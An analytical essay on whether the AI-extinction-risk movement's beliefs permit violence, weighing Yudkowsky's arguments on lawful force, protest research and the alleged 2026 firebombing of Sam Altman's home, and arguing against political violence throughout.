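Scott Alexander had made a similar argument ten years earlier in *Be Nice, At Least Until You Can Coordinate Meanness* (2016). He was explaining why he banned blog commenters for shaming others but allowed polite arguments that society should do more shaming. He compared a libel law, which anyone can read and try to obey, with a group of friends who beat up whoever offends them. Like Yudkowsky, he thought predictability made the law better even if its content was no fairer.

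He also argued, separately from predictability, that one person can hurt somebody at once, but a person who wants the law to do it must first persuade many others, and usually fails. Alexander, who is Jewish, wrote that he would be frightened to hear that skinheads were beating up Jews in alleys, but not that they were petitioning Congress to expel all Jews, because he would expect almost nobody to sign. He called it insane to think that anything legal must be ethical, and saw legality only as the minimum people should have to achieve before they treat others harshly.

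A commenter in a LessWrong thread about violence against AI laboratories argued that if a group sabotages a laboratory without legitimacy, meaning other people's acceptance of its right to act, it puts itself in conflict with the rest of humanity and gains no legitimacy. The commenter added that a group with legitimacy doesn't need sabotage, because it can get a law passed, and officials "with badges and guns" will then close the laboratory.

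These arguments are a good answer to the charge that calling for a treaty amounts to calling for violence. A treaty campaign gives others the chance to object, and no data centre closes unless they are convinced. It is less certain whether the arguments also fit Yudkowsky's 2008 warnings, because his main reason there was that human judgement goes wrong, which also applies to the people who run governments.

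### Whether institutions correct for corrupted hardware

The idea of corrupted hardware came out of a discussion of political revolution in *Why Does Power Corrupt?*, which Yudkowsky published immediately before *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. His story of the reformer who becomes another corrupt ruler supports a rule against overthrowing governments for a good cause, but it gives little reason to trust governments, since by the same theory the existing rulers were probably corrupt too.

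Yudkowsky partly answered the charge in 2008, in a reply to readers of *Why Does Power Corrupt?*. He said society needs some people with power and should praise them when they decline to abuse it. He wanted much higher praise for anyone who found a way to check power, and ranked "the framer of a functioning constitution above the wisest king". So he already thought that people with faulty brains could build institutions that behave better than any of them would alone.

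The earlier invented figures, in which one person approves 90 of 100 justified acts and 4,995 of 99,900 unjustified ones, show how this could work. Suppose an act now needs approval from several bodies, such as a legislature, a court and a foreign government, and each judges no better than that one person.

| Who must approve | Justified acts approved | Unjustified acts approved | Share of approved acts that are justified |
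|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Two bodies with independent errors | 81 | 250 | 24% |
| Three bodies with independent errors | 73 | 12 | 85% |
| Three bodies that share a fifth of their errors | 73 | 1,005 | 7% |

Three poor judges together are far more reliable than one if they make different mistakes. In the last row, all three bodies mistake the same 1% of unjustified acts for justified ones, and most of the improvement disappears.

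Institutions often make the same errors. The United States Congress and the British House of Commons both voted to allow the invasion of Iraq, relying on much the same mistaken intelligence about its weapons. But the UN Security Council, whose members included countries with different interests and less reason to believe the American and British governments, never explicitly approved the invasion.

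By this reasoning, the proposed treaty would protect some countries better than others. The United States and China are rivals, so each has good reason to look for errors in the other's case for using force. But both would benefit from keeping advanced chips from every other country. They could easily make the same self-serving mistake about a third country, and under the draft treaty they would be the Executive Council's only initial members.

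Institutions can also correct errors that their members would not notice alone. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Why Does Power Corrupt?*, a later discussion of the essay, pointed out that rulers come to believe in bad ideas because their yes-men praise those ideas, and admired the custom of an official opposition, whose job is to disagree. In a small example from Yudkowsky, supporters of a national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, and he told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from another country. They later added limits on exporting chips to countries without similar rules, and he thinks his remark may have had some influence.

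A further difficulty is that states can use force on a scale that no individual can match. In a comment on Alexander's post, Eric Rall agreed that taxation does less damage than theft per dollar taken. But because taxation is so well organised, governments take far more than thieves could, and he wasn't sure which did more damage in total. The same problem applies to killing. Requiring wide agreement makes a state less likely to use force mistakenly, but when it does, the result can be a war.

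### Asking someone else to use force

Several readers thought the distinction lets advocates avoid responsibility. One LessWrong commenter could not see why people stop calling an act violence when an official commits it. They gave the example of Breonna Taylor, whom police killed in a 2020 raid on her Louisville home, and who had no idea who was shooting or why. The commenter would not bomb a data centre even with their government's full approval, and they would not ask their country to do it for them because they thought an act is no better when someone else carries it out.

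Yudkowsky agrees with much of this. A LessWrong comment, *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, quotes him as saying that George Orwell and Robert Heinlein taught him to admit that politics rests on force. Orwell had objected to vague language that wins support for brutal policies by hiding the harm they do. Heinlein thought that citizens without guns shouldn't pretend to be morally better than the police and soldiers who defend them. So advocates of a ban enforced by airstrikes must accept some responsibility for the people an airstrike would kill. The German commenter opposed the treaty but respected Yudkowsky for saying this so openly.

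The rule that people should never ask a state to do what they wouldn't do themselves is too strong. Most people wouldn't lock a burglar in their cellar for two years, but they would report one to the police, because they trust a court more than themselves to decide guilt and set the sentence. But the commenter made a narrower objection, that the bombing would be wrong even if the government had already decided on it. Lawful procedure doesn't answer this objection, because it settles only who should decide, and a legislature can approve something terrible.

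The force could also kill people who have no way to avoid it. The managers of a forbidden data centre can avoid an airstrike by shutting it down, but a cleaner on the night shift may not know that it is forbidden. If North Korea answered an airstrike with nuclear weapons, which Yudkowsky thinks unlikely, the people of Seoul could not have saved themselves by obeying any rule. Defenders can correctly say that ordinary wars of self-defence also kill people who did nothing wrong, but then the defence rests on necessity and proportion, and no longer on the victims' ability to avoid the force.

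### States that break their own rules

A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denied that the difference depends on whether a state is acting. The reader's example was the English Civil War of the 1640s, in which Parliament fought King Charles I. The reader thought Parliament's force was legitimate because it upheld rules that the Crown was breaking, not because Parliament was already part of the state.

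Another reader, from Russia, found the distinction unintuitive and later explained why. They wrote that in countries with the rule of law, governments make laws so that people will keep them. In Russia, the laws on fraud and extremism are so broad that almost everyone breaks one. The authorities can then punish anyone they like while claiming to follow the rules, so people cannot avoid legal force by behaving well.

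Even a country with working courts can use the law unpredictably. American law treats a nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone draws it up. One commenter suggested asking officials to rule on an AI that could produce such a design, in the hope that they would declare the whole system a state secret and so bring the most advanced models under government control. This might be legal, but AI developers could not have known from the way people have understood the law until now that they were breaking it.

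Yudkowsky had allowed for some of this by limiting his claim to a "high-functioning ideal state". His argument is about force with certain qualities, and a government is only its usual source. This makes the argument more consistent but less convenient for advocates, who can't defend every act of enforcement on the grounds that a state would carry it out.

The example of Charles I also gives little support to anyone who wants to act alone against an AI company. Parliament was a large assembly, and it could accuse the king of breaking rules he had publicly accepted, such as the Petition of Right of 1628, which forbade taxes without Parliament's consent. No comparable public rule forbids trying to build a superintelligence. Someone who attacks a developer today is therefore punishing it under a private rule, based on a forecast that the developer probably rejects.

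The events that followed in England closely fit the pattern Yudkowsky described in 2008. The army threw out the members of Parliament who wanted to negotiate with the king, and the rest had him tried and beheaded. Within five years the army's commander, Oliver Cromwell, had dismissed the remaining members too and become head of state.

### Rebellions that people admire

If unlawful force is always wrong, then so were the American Revolution and the German officers' attempt to kill Hitler in 1944. Few of Yudkowsky's readers would accept that, and some of them tried to explain why the Americans were different in a long exchange under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

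One reader suggested that the colonists had only declared a new government and then defended it against attack. Another replied that declaring independence was itself illegal, and that by this reasoning anyone could declare himself a sovereign nation and ignore the law. A third listed dates showing that the colonists were already fighting in April 1775 and invaded Quebec that year, before they declared independence in July 1776. A better explanation was that the colonists' leaders claimed to be defending particular rights that English law already recognised. Another reader thought that political violence makes sense only when people have no alternative, such as elections.

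Together, these suggestions put the American rebels between a lawful government and a lone attacker. They had no votes in the British Parliament, but they acted through a congress of delegates from the colonies, argued for years beforehand and published their reasons. The German officers had even less chance to act lawfully, because Hitler had abolished elections and free debate. People who fear AI can still vote, sue, publish and stand for office in most of the countries where companies build it. They can therefore admire both rebellions without treating them as an excuse for violence.

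Yudkowsky did not rule out such exceptions completely. In a passage of *Why Does Power Corrupt?* that a reader quoted, he admitted that someone might in theory resist the temptation of power and still have "no ethical choice left, except to grab the crown". He added that anyone claiming this would face "a large burden of skepticism".

### A state acting alone

The arguments for lawful force depend on two separate conditions. Yudkowsky relies mainly on people's ability to foresee the force and avoid it. The answer to corrupted hardware requires that people with different interests agree to the force before anyone uses it. A law passed by a working democracy usually meets both conditions, but some of the acts in this dispute meet only one or neither.

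| Act | Can those it harms foresee and avoid it? | Must people with different interests agree first? |
|---|---|---|
| A private attack on an AI executive | No | No |
| A company's pivotal act against its rivals | Probably not | No |
| Closing a data centre at home under a published law | Yes | Yes, in a working democracy |
| Declaring existing AI models secret under an old law | No | No, though courts may review it later |
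| One state's airstrike abroad after a public warning | The operators can, but not everyone nearby | Not abroad, and perhaps not at home |
| An airstrike approved by the Security Council, after a warning | The operators can, but not everyone nearby | Yes |

An airstrike by one state on a foreign data centre is the hardest case for advocates. Max Weber defined a state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force within a territory. Nobody has such a monopoly over the world. If every country could decide for itself which foreign data centres were too dangerous, dozens of governments would be possible attackers, each with its own standard, and a developer could not learn all those standards.

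A clear warning from one government helps with that problem but does nothing about bias. A president who orders an airstrike may have consulted only advisers who owe him their jobs, and he may sincerely believe that he is saving humanity while also protecting his country's lead in AI. He would closely resemble the person Yudkowsky described in 2008. The draft treaty would let such a president attack first and face review afterwards, so it offers less protection against bias than the advocates' own arguments require.

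### When the law never comes

One reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* asked what should happen "when the Law refuses to act", given how much technology companies can spend on lobbying. Another replied that, from Yudkowsky's perspective, humanity then goes extinct, hopefully with some dignity.

The law may well be slow even without lobbying. Another commenter observed that governments have usually restricted dangerous technology only after a disaster or a near miss. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the treaty against chemical weapons came after Iraq's gas attack on Halabja in 1988. The commenter called this a catch-22 for AI, because the event that would persuade governments is the one advocates want to prevent.

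The checks that stop bad uses of force also stop good ones. In the invented example, three bodies reject 27 of the 100 justified acts, whereas a single person rejects 10. If ten governments had to agree, and each approved 90% of justified measures, together they would approve only about 35%. So a treaty's failure doesn't show that it was a bad idea. But campaigners who accept a legislature's decision only when they win have not let it correct their bias.

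Predictable force and public agreement are valuable because of their results, and someone who expects everyone to die can always say that survival is worth more. The distinction between lawful and unlawful force therefore fails to answer this person when the stakes are high enough. The 2008 warning is a stronger reply, because anyone who concludes that the law has failed for good and that nothing else is left does so alone and under great temptation. Yudkowsky's burden of scepticism applies to this kind of claim, though he did not say who should judge whether someone had met that burden.

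## Is the advocates' case against violence one of principle or only of what works?

People who think AI will kill everyone, and that no law will come in time, can seem to have every reason to turn to violence. Critics of the AI-risk movement say that its beliefs lead there, whatever its leaders want. One critic made this case in Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, shortly after the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. The argument has four steps:

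1. AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction.
2. The greater a harm is, the more extreme the measures people may take to prevent it.
3. Lawful means, such as petitions and legislation, are failing or too slow.
4. So advocates must either endorse violence or admit that they don't mean what they say about extinction.

The critic's last step is to ask what advocates will do if democracy proves too slow and the companies keep going. He grants that the leaders who condemned the attack seem sincere, but says no prominent figure in the movement has answered the question. Yudkowsky answered it four years earlier in "Death with Dignity", where he refused to do anything extreme and unethical that wouldn't save the world.

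The conclusion follows from the first three steps only with the unstated assumption that violence would make extinction less likely. A fire may justify breaking a window to reach someone inside, but not breaking windows across the street. People who reject the argument can deny any of its premises, including this one.

| Reply | Premise it denies |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is not that dangerous | Extinction is likely |
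| Violence would be wrong even if it worked | Greater harms always justify more extreme measures |
| Governments can still agree on a ban | Lawful means are failing |
| Violence would not reduce the danger | Violence would help (unstated) |

Advocates can't argue against violence by denying the danger, but they can say there is still time for a treaty. A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* added that a campaign for legislation is far easier to win than a fight with the American and Chinese armed forces, which would protect their countries' AI projects. But the hope of a treaty gets harder to defend each year without one, so advocates rely mostly on arguing that violence would fail or that it would be wrong even if it worked.

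Yudkowsky also answers a cruder version of the charge, in which people reject the danger of extinction because believing in it might lead someone to violence. He calls this deranged, since how someone might react to a danger doesn't affect whether it is real. Even if every advocate were a hypocrite, that would not be evidence about whether superintelligence is safe.

### Why Yudkowsky expects violence to fail

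Yudkowsky argues that a ban must hold everywhere, because if data centres were legal only in Iceland, a company there could still build the superintelligence that kills everyone. Attacking one person or building can't produce a worldwide ban. He thinks an attack would barely slow the work either, because the industry can replace anyone it loses.

He argues that if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut his laboratory down, Google would replace him. He thinks that if Google's founders closed all its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed, because Nvidia can sell every chip it makes. And if the person about to make the next discovery died, somebody else would make it a few months later.

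Yudkowsky contrasts this with causes in which partial success counts. Campaigners who stop one coal-fired power station leave a little less carbon dioxide in the air, and opponents of abortion who change the law in one state may prevent a thousand abortions a year. But if someone shut down 5% of AI research, he expects everyone would still die, only slightly later. The delay would be less than 5%, because researchers work in parallel and losing a few does not slow the field proportionally.

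He compares violence against AI developers to killing puppies to save a child with cancer. A parent doesn't need to decide how certain the diagnosis must be to justify killing them, because "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer". Desperation can make someone willing to do a terrible thing, but it is no reason to think that doing it would help.

A reader thought the comparison would not persuade the people who most needed it, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas an attacker probably sees Altman as one of the causes of the race to build AI. The reader suggested a man who kills cigarette smokers so that his daughter's cancer won't return. This is a better match because smoking does cause cancer, though killing smokers still wouldn't help his daughter.

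Others questioned whether a delay is worth so little. One reader, defending local political campaigns and not violence, argued that closing Google's laboratory might gain months in which to pass laws or make progress on alignment. An attack might also gain time, but if it made politicians avoid the movement, it could easily do more harm than good, like the desperate schemes that Yudkowsky rejected in "Death with Dignity". So the argument depends on how much political damage an attack would do, which people planning one are badly placed to estimate.

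Readers also suggested that an attack might frighten other executives into stopping, or draw attention to the cause. One pointed to the 2024 killing of Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, after which many Americans discussed the conduct of health insurers. The reader thought the killing had arguably influenced policy in the short term, but gave no evidence. Even if it had, a ban on superintelligence, unlike a change to one country's insurance rules, needs the agreement of rival governments, and they have no reason to trust a movement they associate with murder.

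Yudkowsky finds further support in taunts from a few accelerationists, people who want AI to advance faster. They had taunted AI-risk advocates for not being violent, and he infers that they expected violence to help accelerationism. This is weak evidence, since people who taunt strangers online may not have thought about the consequences. One of the posts he reproduced turned out to be a joke making the same point as his essay.

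### What research on protest and rebellion shows

Yudkowsky writes that statistics show nonviolent movements reaching their goals more often, especially in countries with working police, but he cites no study, and several readers asked for the figures. The best known come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), in which the political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They defined a campaign as a lasting, organised series of events with a goal, and judged its success by comparing the group's demands with what it got. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

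They explain the difference by the number of people a peaceful campaign can attract and the risks a government takes in repressing it. More people will join a boycott than an armed uprising. Soldiers and officials are also more willing to change sides when the opposition isn't trying to kill them, and a government that shoots unarmed protesters may lose support at home and abroad.

A lone attack on an executive has none of these advantages, but they didn't count that kind of violence. They studied major rebellions against states and did not directly compare terrorism with nonviolence. For terrorism they cite the political scientist Max Abrahms, who found that terrorist groups achieved their policy aims only 7% of the time. Abrahms nevertheless concluded that groups choose terrorism because they would do worse without it, so the low figure doesn't by itself show that peaceful methods would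 have served those groups better.

Comparing success rates can also mislead. Groups with few supporters, or with an especially brutal government to fight, may be more likely to take up arms and more likely to lose even if they don't. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by using chance events, such as rain, that affect whether protests happen. Dickens (2025), in *Do Protests Work?*, reviewed studies of this kind. Because people often cancel protests when it rains, researchers can compare places that had unexpected rain on the day of a protest with places that stayed dry, and attribute later differences in voting to the protest.

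Dickens pooled results from the Tea Party protests, the 2017 Women's March and the first Earth Day, and found that peaceful protests raised support for their cause by about 1.6 percentage points. He had only one comparable study of violence, by Omar Wasow, on riots and other violent protests in the United States in the 1960s. Those protests moved the vote among white people an estimated 5.6 points against the protesters' side, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1 point to more than 10. Dickens disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US, which organises protests against AI development. He also said he would advise against violence whatever the study had found.

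A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* had made a review of the research a few months earlier and gave three estimates:

- a 90% chance that peaceful protest works;
- an 80% chance that violent protest does not work;
- a 40% chance that violent protest backfires.

If backfiring is one way of not working, this leaves about a 40% chance that violent protest makes little difference and about a 20% chance that it helps. The reader relied partly on laboratory experiments in which people read news reports about protests and then rated the protesters' cause. Reports of peaceful protests raised support by a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. Reports of violent protests lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect. The reader thought the attack on Altman's house was more like a violent protest than an uprising, and admitted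 that no good study compares an entirely peaceful movement with one that is partly violent.

Another reader objected that nobody wants to write a paper showing that violent protest works and that no reviewer wants to approve one. Such publication bias is possible, but researchers have published against the usual finding. *Violence, What is It Good for?* (Onursal, Hobbs and Wright, 2023) argues that repeated waves of rioting make protesters more likely to succeed, because they learn how the government responds while the government runs out of resources and will. This mechanism needs crowds who return repeatedly, so it would not help someone acting alone. Chenoweth also began her research suspecting that only violence had ever brought major political change, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019).

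The same objector thought that researchers miscount successes, because groups that win through violence later hide it or justify it. His example was the Weathermen, American radicals who planted bombs in the 1970s, some of whom later held sought-after university posts. Someone replied that the members' careers don't show whether their bombs advanced the group's aims. The two sides also disagreed about Hamas. One counted the absence of an independent Palestine as a failure, while the other counted Israel's growing isolation as a success, though one that came with grievous losses. Their disagreement shows how much a success rate can depend on which aim a researcher counts.

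The measured advantage of nonviolence also depends on what counts as violence, since many mass campaigns include some rioting. Suppose, using invented figures, that 53 of 100 campaigns classed as nonviolent succeeded, but 30 of the 100 involved serious riots and 20 of those 30 succeeded. Without those 30, the nonviolent success rate would be 47%. If a researcher added them to 100 violent campaigns with 26 successes, the violent rate would rise to 35%, and the gap would shrink from 27 points to 12. Scholars do dispute the real data. Alexei Anisin questioned the dataset that researchers use for such comparisons, and Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, accepted his critique as a useful way to examine the weaknesses of nonviolent action as well as its strengths.

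The research therefore supports Yudkowsky's general claim only moderately. It offers little evidence either way about lone attackers, and his argument against them depends much more on how easily AI companies can replace people than on the record of past rebellions. Violence would also probably hurt advocates politically. According to the theory in *Does Violent Protest Backfire?*, people who see a group use violence find it less reasonable, identify with it less and support it less, while giving more support to its opponents. Here, those opponents would include companies that want no new limits on AI.

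### Wrong even if it worked

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mainly about AI, relies on principle. He thinks it likely that AI will kill everyone, so he accepts the premise that is supposed to push advocates towards violence. Yet in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, which he wrote after the attack, he condemns all violence except what the state needs to enforce the law, and adds that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". Because he denies that a great enough harm justifies every measure that might prevent it, he can believe in the danger and reject violence without contradicting himself.

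Mowshowitz doesn't explain why violence is immoral, because he assumes that almost everybody already agrees. He thinks advocates spend so much time on the less obvious point, that violence wouldn't work, for the same reason. He has no patience with critics who conclude that someone who calls violence useless would commit it if it were useful. He compares them to a person who asks "would you still love me if I was a worm?" and then gets angry at having had to ask.

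This is a fair defence of someone who has condemned violence and is then told to condemn it again in different words. It is less convincing for a movement whose best-known writers often judge acts by their results. Outsiders want to know what such people would do if circumstances changed, and they can't learn that from a statement that violence is useless today. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay said that long arguments about whether terrorism works make some people uneasy because the speaker isn't giving the usual moral response. Listeners can't easily follow the reasoning, so they can't predict what the speaker might justify next.

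Alexander, in *Less Utilitarian Than Thou*, questions whether people who calculate about morality are really more willing to break rules for a good end. He often identifies as a utilitarian, someone who wants to do as much good as possible for everyone affected, but he says he is much less willing than most people to do bad things for the greater good. He opposes or doubts several policies that many non-utilitarians accept:

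- banning misinformation or hateful speech;
- making children attend school;
- shading the truth to prevent a panic;
- blocking traffic or damaging property in a protest;
- shaming people, or publishing their private details, for being on the wrong side.

He thinks each of these breaks an ordinary moral rule for the sake of a larger benefit. People call him a utilitarian for quite different views, such as that people should be allowed to sell their organs or that more effort should go into preventing human extinction. He suspects that arithmetic about human lives makes them uncomfortable, and that they explain this discomfort by saying utilitarians would do evil for the greater good.

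Alexander's argument weakens the assumption that calculating people must be dangerous, but he writes about himself and doesn't survey utilitarians or AI-risk advocates. His list also depends on his wording, since most parents don't think of school as imprisonment. And none of his examples involves killing someone to prevent extinction, so they can't show how people would behave when they think everyone's life is at stake. *Mix Math and Morality in Moderation*, a reply on another blog, calls the charge Alexander answers a straw man. Its author worries more about utilitarians who treat their theory as the one true morality and stick to it even when it conflicts with intuition or tradition.

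### Can a calculation support a rule against calculating?

In 2008 Yudkowsky told people tempted to do something terrible not to reconsider whether it was justified, but in 2026 he tried to dissuade them by doing that analysis himself. He writes that some readers might accept that people who fear extinction can have morals, while others would not, so "there is one analysis that answers for all: It would not work." If that were his only reason, he would have to withdraw his objection once somebody found an attack that worked.

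Some people drew this conclusion and asked Yudkowsky on Twitter whether he would support terrorism if it could stop AI. According to a comment under the essay, he replied that he hadn't said that and linked to *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. So the older rule was still his answer to what he would do if violence worked.

The two reasons are compatible. A person can refuse to rob a bank because robbery is wrong and also tell a less scrupulous friend that the vault is empty. The friend needs the second reason only because the first didn't persuade him. Others in AI safety gave much the same explanation. They said that murder is evil for the usual reasons, but that this isn't very persuasive to someone already contemplating it.

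The practical argument against violence could still weaken the moral one by making readers think the matter is open to calculation. Suppose 1,000 people fear extinction, and the moral rule alone stops 990 of them from considering violence. If the argument that violence would fail persuades 7 of the other 10, only 3 remain open to violence. Suppose the argument also leads some of the 990 to doubt the rule, but persuades 70% of those people that violence would fail. It would then do more harm than good only if more than 23 people came to doubt the rule because of it. These numbers are invented, but an essay pleading for nonviolence seems unlikely to unsettle that many people, especially if it states the moral rule as plainly as the calculation.

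Yudkowsky's calculation is also safer than the kind he warned against. He thought the human brain was biased towards finding excuses for breaking rules, and here he concludes that people should keep one. He reasoned in advance about a whole class of acts, much as he had when arguing for the rules in his 2008 essays. A would-be attacker who calculates that his own case is different is doing what Yudkowsky forbade in those essays. The weakness is that Yudkowsky invites this person to check the reasoning, and someone with a biased estimate of the benefits may get a different answer.

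Yudkowsky's reasoning also depends on facts that could change. If building superintelligence ever depended on one irreplaceable person, he could no longer say that stopping that person would achieve nothing. The 2008 rule would still apply, because it doesn't depend on how the AI industry works. That makes it a principle, but Yudkowsky defends it by its results. Mowshowitz takes the firmer position that violence is wrong with no exceptions.

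Critics can point to Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* as evidence that he sets his principle aside when he expects an act to succeed. The title of the 2008 essay is weaker evidence. A commenter in *Scott Alexander on Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX and Effective Altruism*, a discussion on the forum The Motte, thought the words "Among Humans" left "an implicit out" for people who could get away with lying, cheating or stealing. This misreads the title, because those people are human too.

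The reader who found the long arguments unsettling wanted an explanation connecting Yudkowsky's calculation to ordinary morality. The reader suggested trust, as Yudkowsky had in *Prices or Bindings*, because people may need to trust one another most when the world is about to end. This reason would rule out violence even by someone who expected it to work. The reader wasn't sure the explanation was true, but thought Yudkowsky might have worked it out well enough to know.

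## Do advocates share responsibility when someone turns to violence?

Yudkowsky wrote his 2026 essay against violence shortly after an attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The man police arrested had written about human extinction from AI and posted on a public server run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development. Some critics blamed the people who had spent years warning about extinction. These critics could be making any of three independent charges: that the advocates' beliefs permit violence, that their language makes it more likely, or that they took too little care over who might be listening.

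### The attack and the court case

The federal allegations come from *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), a statement an FBI agent swore to obtain an arrest warrant. It alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a petrol bomb at two neighbouring houses that Altman owned. The bomb set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

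Officers found a document he had apparently written. According to Villalobos, it said he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and it listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. It also encouraged others to commit similar crimes and discussed the danger of extinction from AI.

Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison. They also charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that in federal law includes incendiary bombs. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said it would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

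California brought eight charges of its own, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that those charges carry possible sentences of 19 years to life.

His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She told the court that he had no criminal record, had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February, and had more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor replied that the defendant had planned the attack for weeks and that only luck had prevented deaths. The judge accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill, but refused bail to protect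 the public.

In June, SFist's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) cited a *San Francisco Chronicle* report that police were looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but if someone did help him, the common view that he acted alone would be wrong.

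On 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets some California defendants receive treatment instead of standing trial. His lawyers said they were not seeking it for the time being, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Ward said the defendant was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. The allegations were still unproven, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to test whether the prosecution had enough evidence for a trial.

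### What links him to the movement

PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama was not one of its activists. It said he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages, and had no other involvement. PauseAI has good reason to play down the link, but investigators can check the message count against the server's records.

The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), citing the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, reports that one of the attacker's 34 messages, written in early December, said it was time to act. A moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. PauseAI called the message ambiguous. It banned his account after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as usual after a ban, but stopped on realising that investigators might need them.

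The Decoder also found six long posts he had published on the newsletter site Substack between January and March. In one, he warned of extinction and expressed admiration for people willing to kill or die for their ideas. So he seems to have shared the movement's forecast without accepting its rule against violence. But his lawyer told reporters in May that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger from AI.

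People in the movement condemned the attack at once. PauseAI wished Altman and his family safety and said that violence against anyone was the opposite of everything it stood for. Yudkowsky responded with the essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Liron Shapira, host of *Doom Debates*, a programme about AI extinction risk, said the attack had no excuse and no silver lining.

Reports of a second attack made the violence look like a campaign. Two days after the fire, police arrested two people for negligently firing a gun near Altman's home, and a local newspaper reported that the house appeared to have been the target. Mowshowitz noted that an OpenAI spokesperson then told Fox News the incident had no connection to Altman. Shapira still mentioned it alongside the petrol bomb when he recorded a debate about the attack a few days later.

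People looking for speech to blame can easily settle on whatever they last found hurtful. Before anyone knew who the suspect was or had linked the attack to AI-risk advocates, Altman connected it with a critical *New Yorker* profile of him, which he had called "incendiary". He later withdrew the word, saying he had chosen it badly on a tough day.

### Other grievances against AI

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots into the house of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis who had supported a data centre in his district. A note under his doormat read "No Data Centers". The note gives no sign that whoever left it feared superintelligence. People who live near data centres often object to higher electricity bills, heavy water use and strain on the power grid, and they would have the same complaints even if AI never became more capable.

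Many other people are angry about AI for reasons that have nothing to do with extinction. Some have lost work to it or expect to. Others object to governments using it for surveillance and war, or blame a chatbot for harming someone they love. Hundreds of millions of people may share at least one of these worries, yet only a handful of alleged attackers have acted on them. So a grievance can help explain why an attacker chose his target, but it can't explain why he attacked when nearly everyone else who shared it did not.

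The worst reaction Mowshowitz found came from the general public. In the comments on an Instagram post, people cheered the attack and encouraged another, for reasons he says had nothing to do with extinction. The comments reminded him of how many people reacted to the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. He also points out that threats against Republicans and Democrats have become more common, which needs an explanation other than AI.

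The case against Moreno-Gama differs from the one in Indianapolis because his alleged writings were about extinction, so advocates can't dismiss it as a dispute over jobs or electricity. But critics are also wrong to count every attack on the AI industry as a result of extinction warnings.

### Is a policy backed by force a call for violence?

After the attack, Shapira offered to debate anyone who thought people like him had called for violence. John Alioto, an engineer who has built AI systems for 25 years, accepted, and Shapira published the debate as *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* They argued mostly about the TIME article in which Yudkowsky advocated being willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

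Shapira agreed that an airstrike is violence. But he compared a policy to a tree of possibilities, in which the airstrike is on one branch, which others can avoid by keeping the treaty. He thought it misleading to describe the whole tree as a call for violence, because every law that governments enforce also has a branch that ends in violence.

Alioto objected that the article made no exceptions for allies, countries that never signed the treaty, or people working inside a data centre. He asked whether the plan was to bomb a data centre underneath the Kremlin whatever the consequences. These are serious objections to the policy, but they concern what states should do, and even a reckless state policy need not permit anyone to attack a private house.

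Alioto said that blaming advocates for someone else's crimes "makes no sense", because they weren't involved in the attack and had disavowed it. He did complain that violent rhetoric does harm, but that can be true even if only the attacker is guilty of the crime.

The evidence favours the advocates on the question of what the movement's views permit. Its best-known writers say only states may use force, so an attack on Altman's home breaks that rule as well as the older one against murder for a good cause. The sworn statement against Moreno-Gama mentions neither Yudkowsky nor airstrikes. If he did read the TIME article, he read a proposal for governments, and would have had to ignore most of it to find support for what he allegedly did.

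### Do the warnings make violence more likely?

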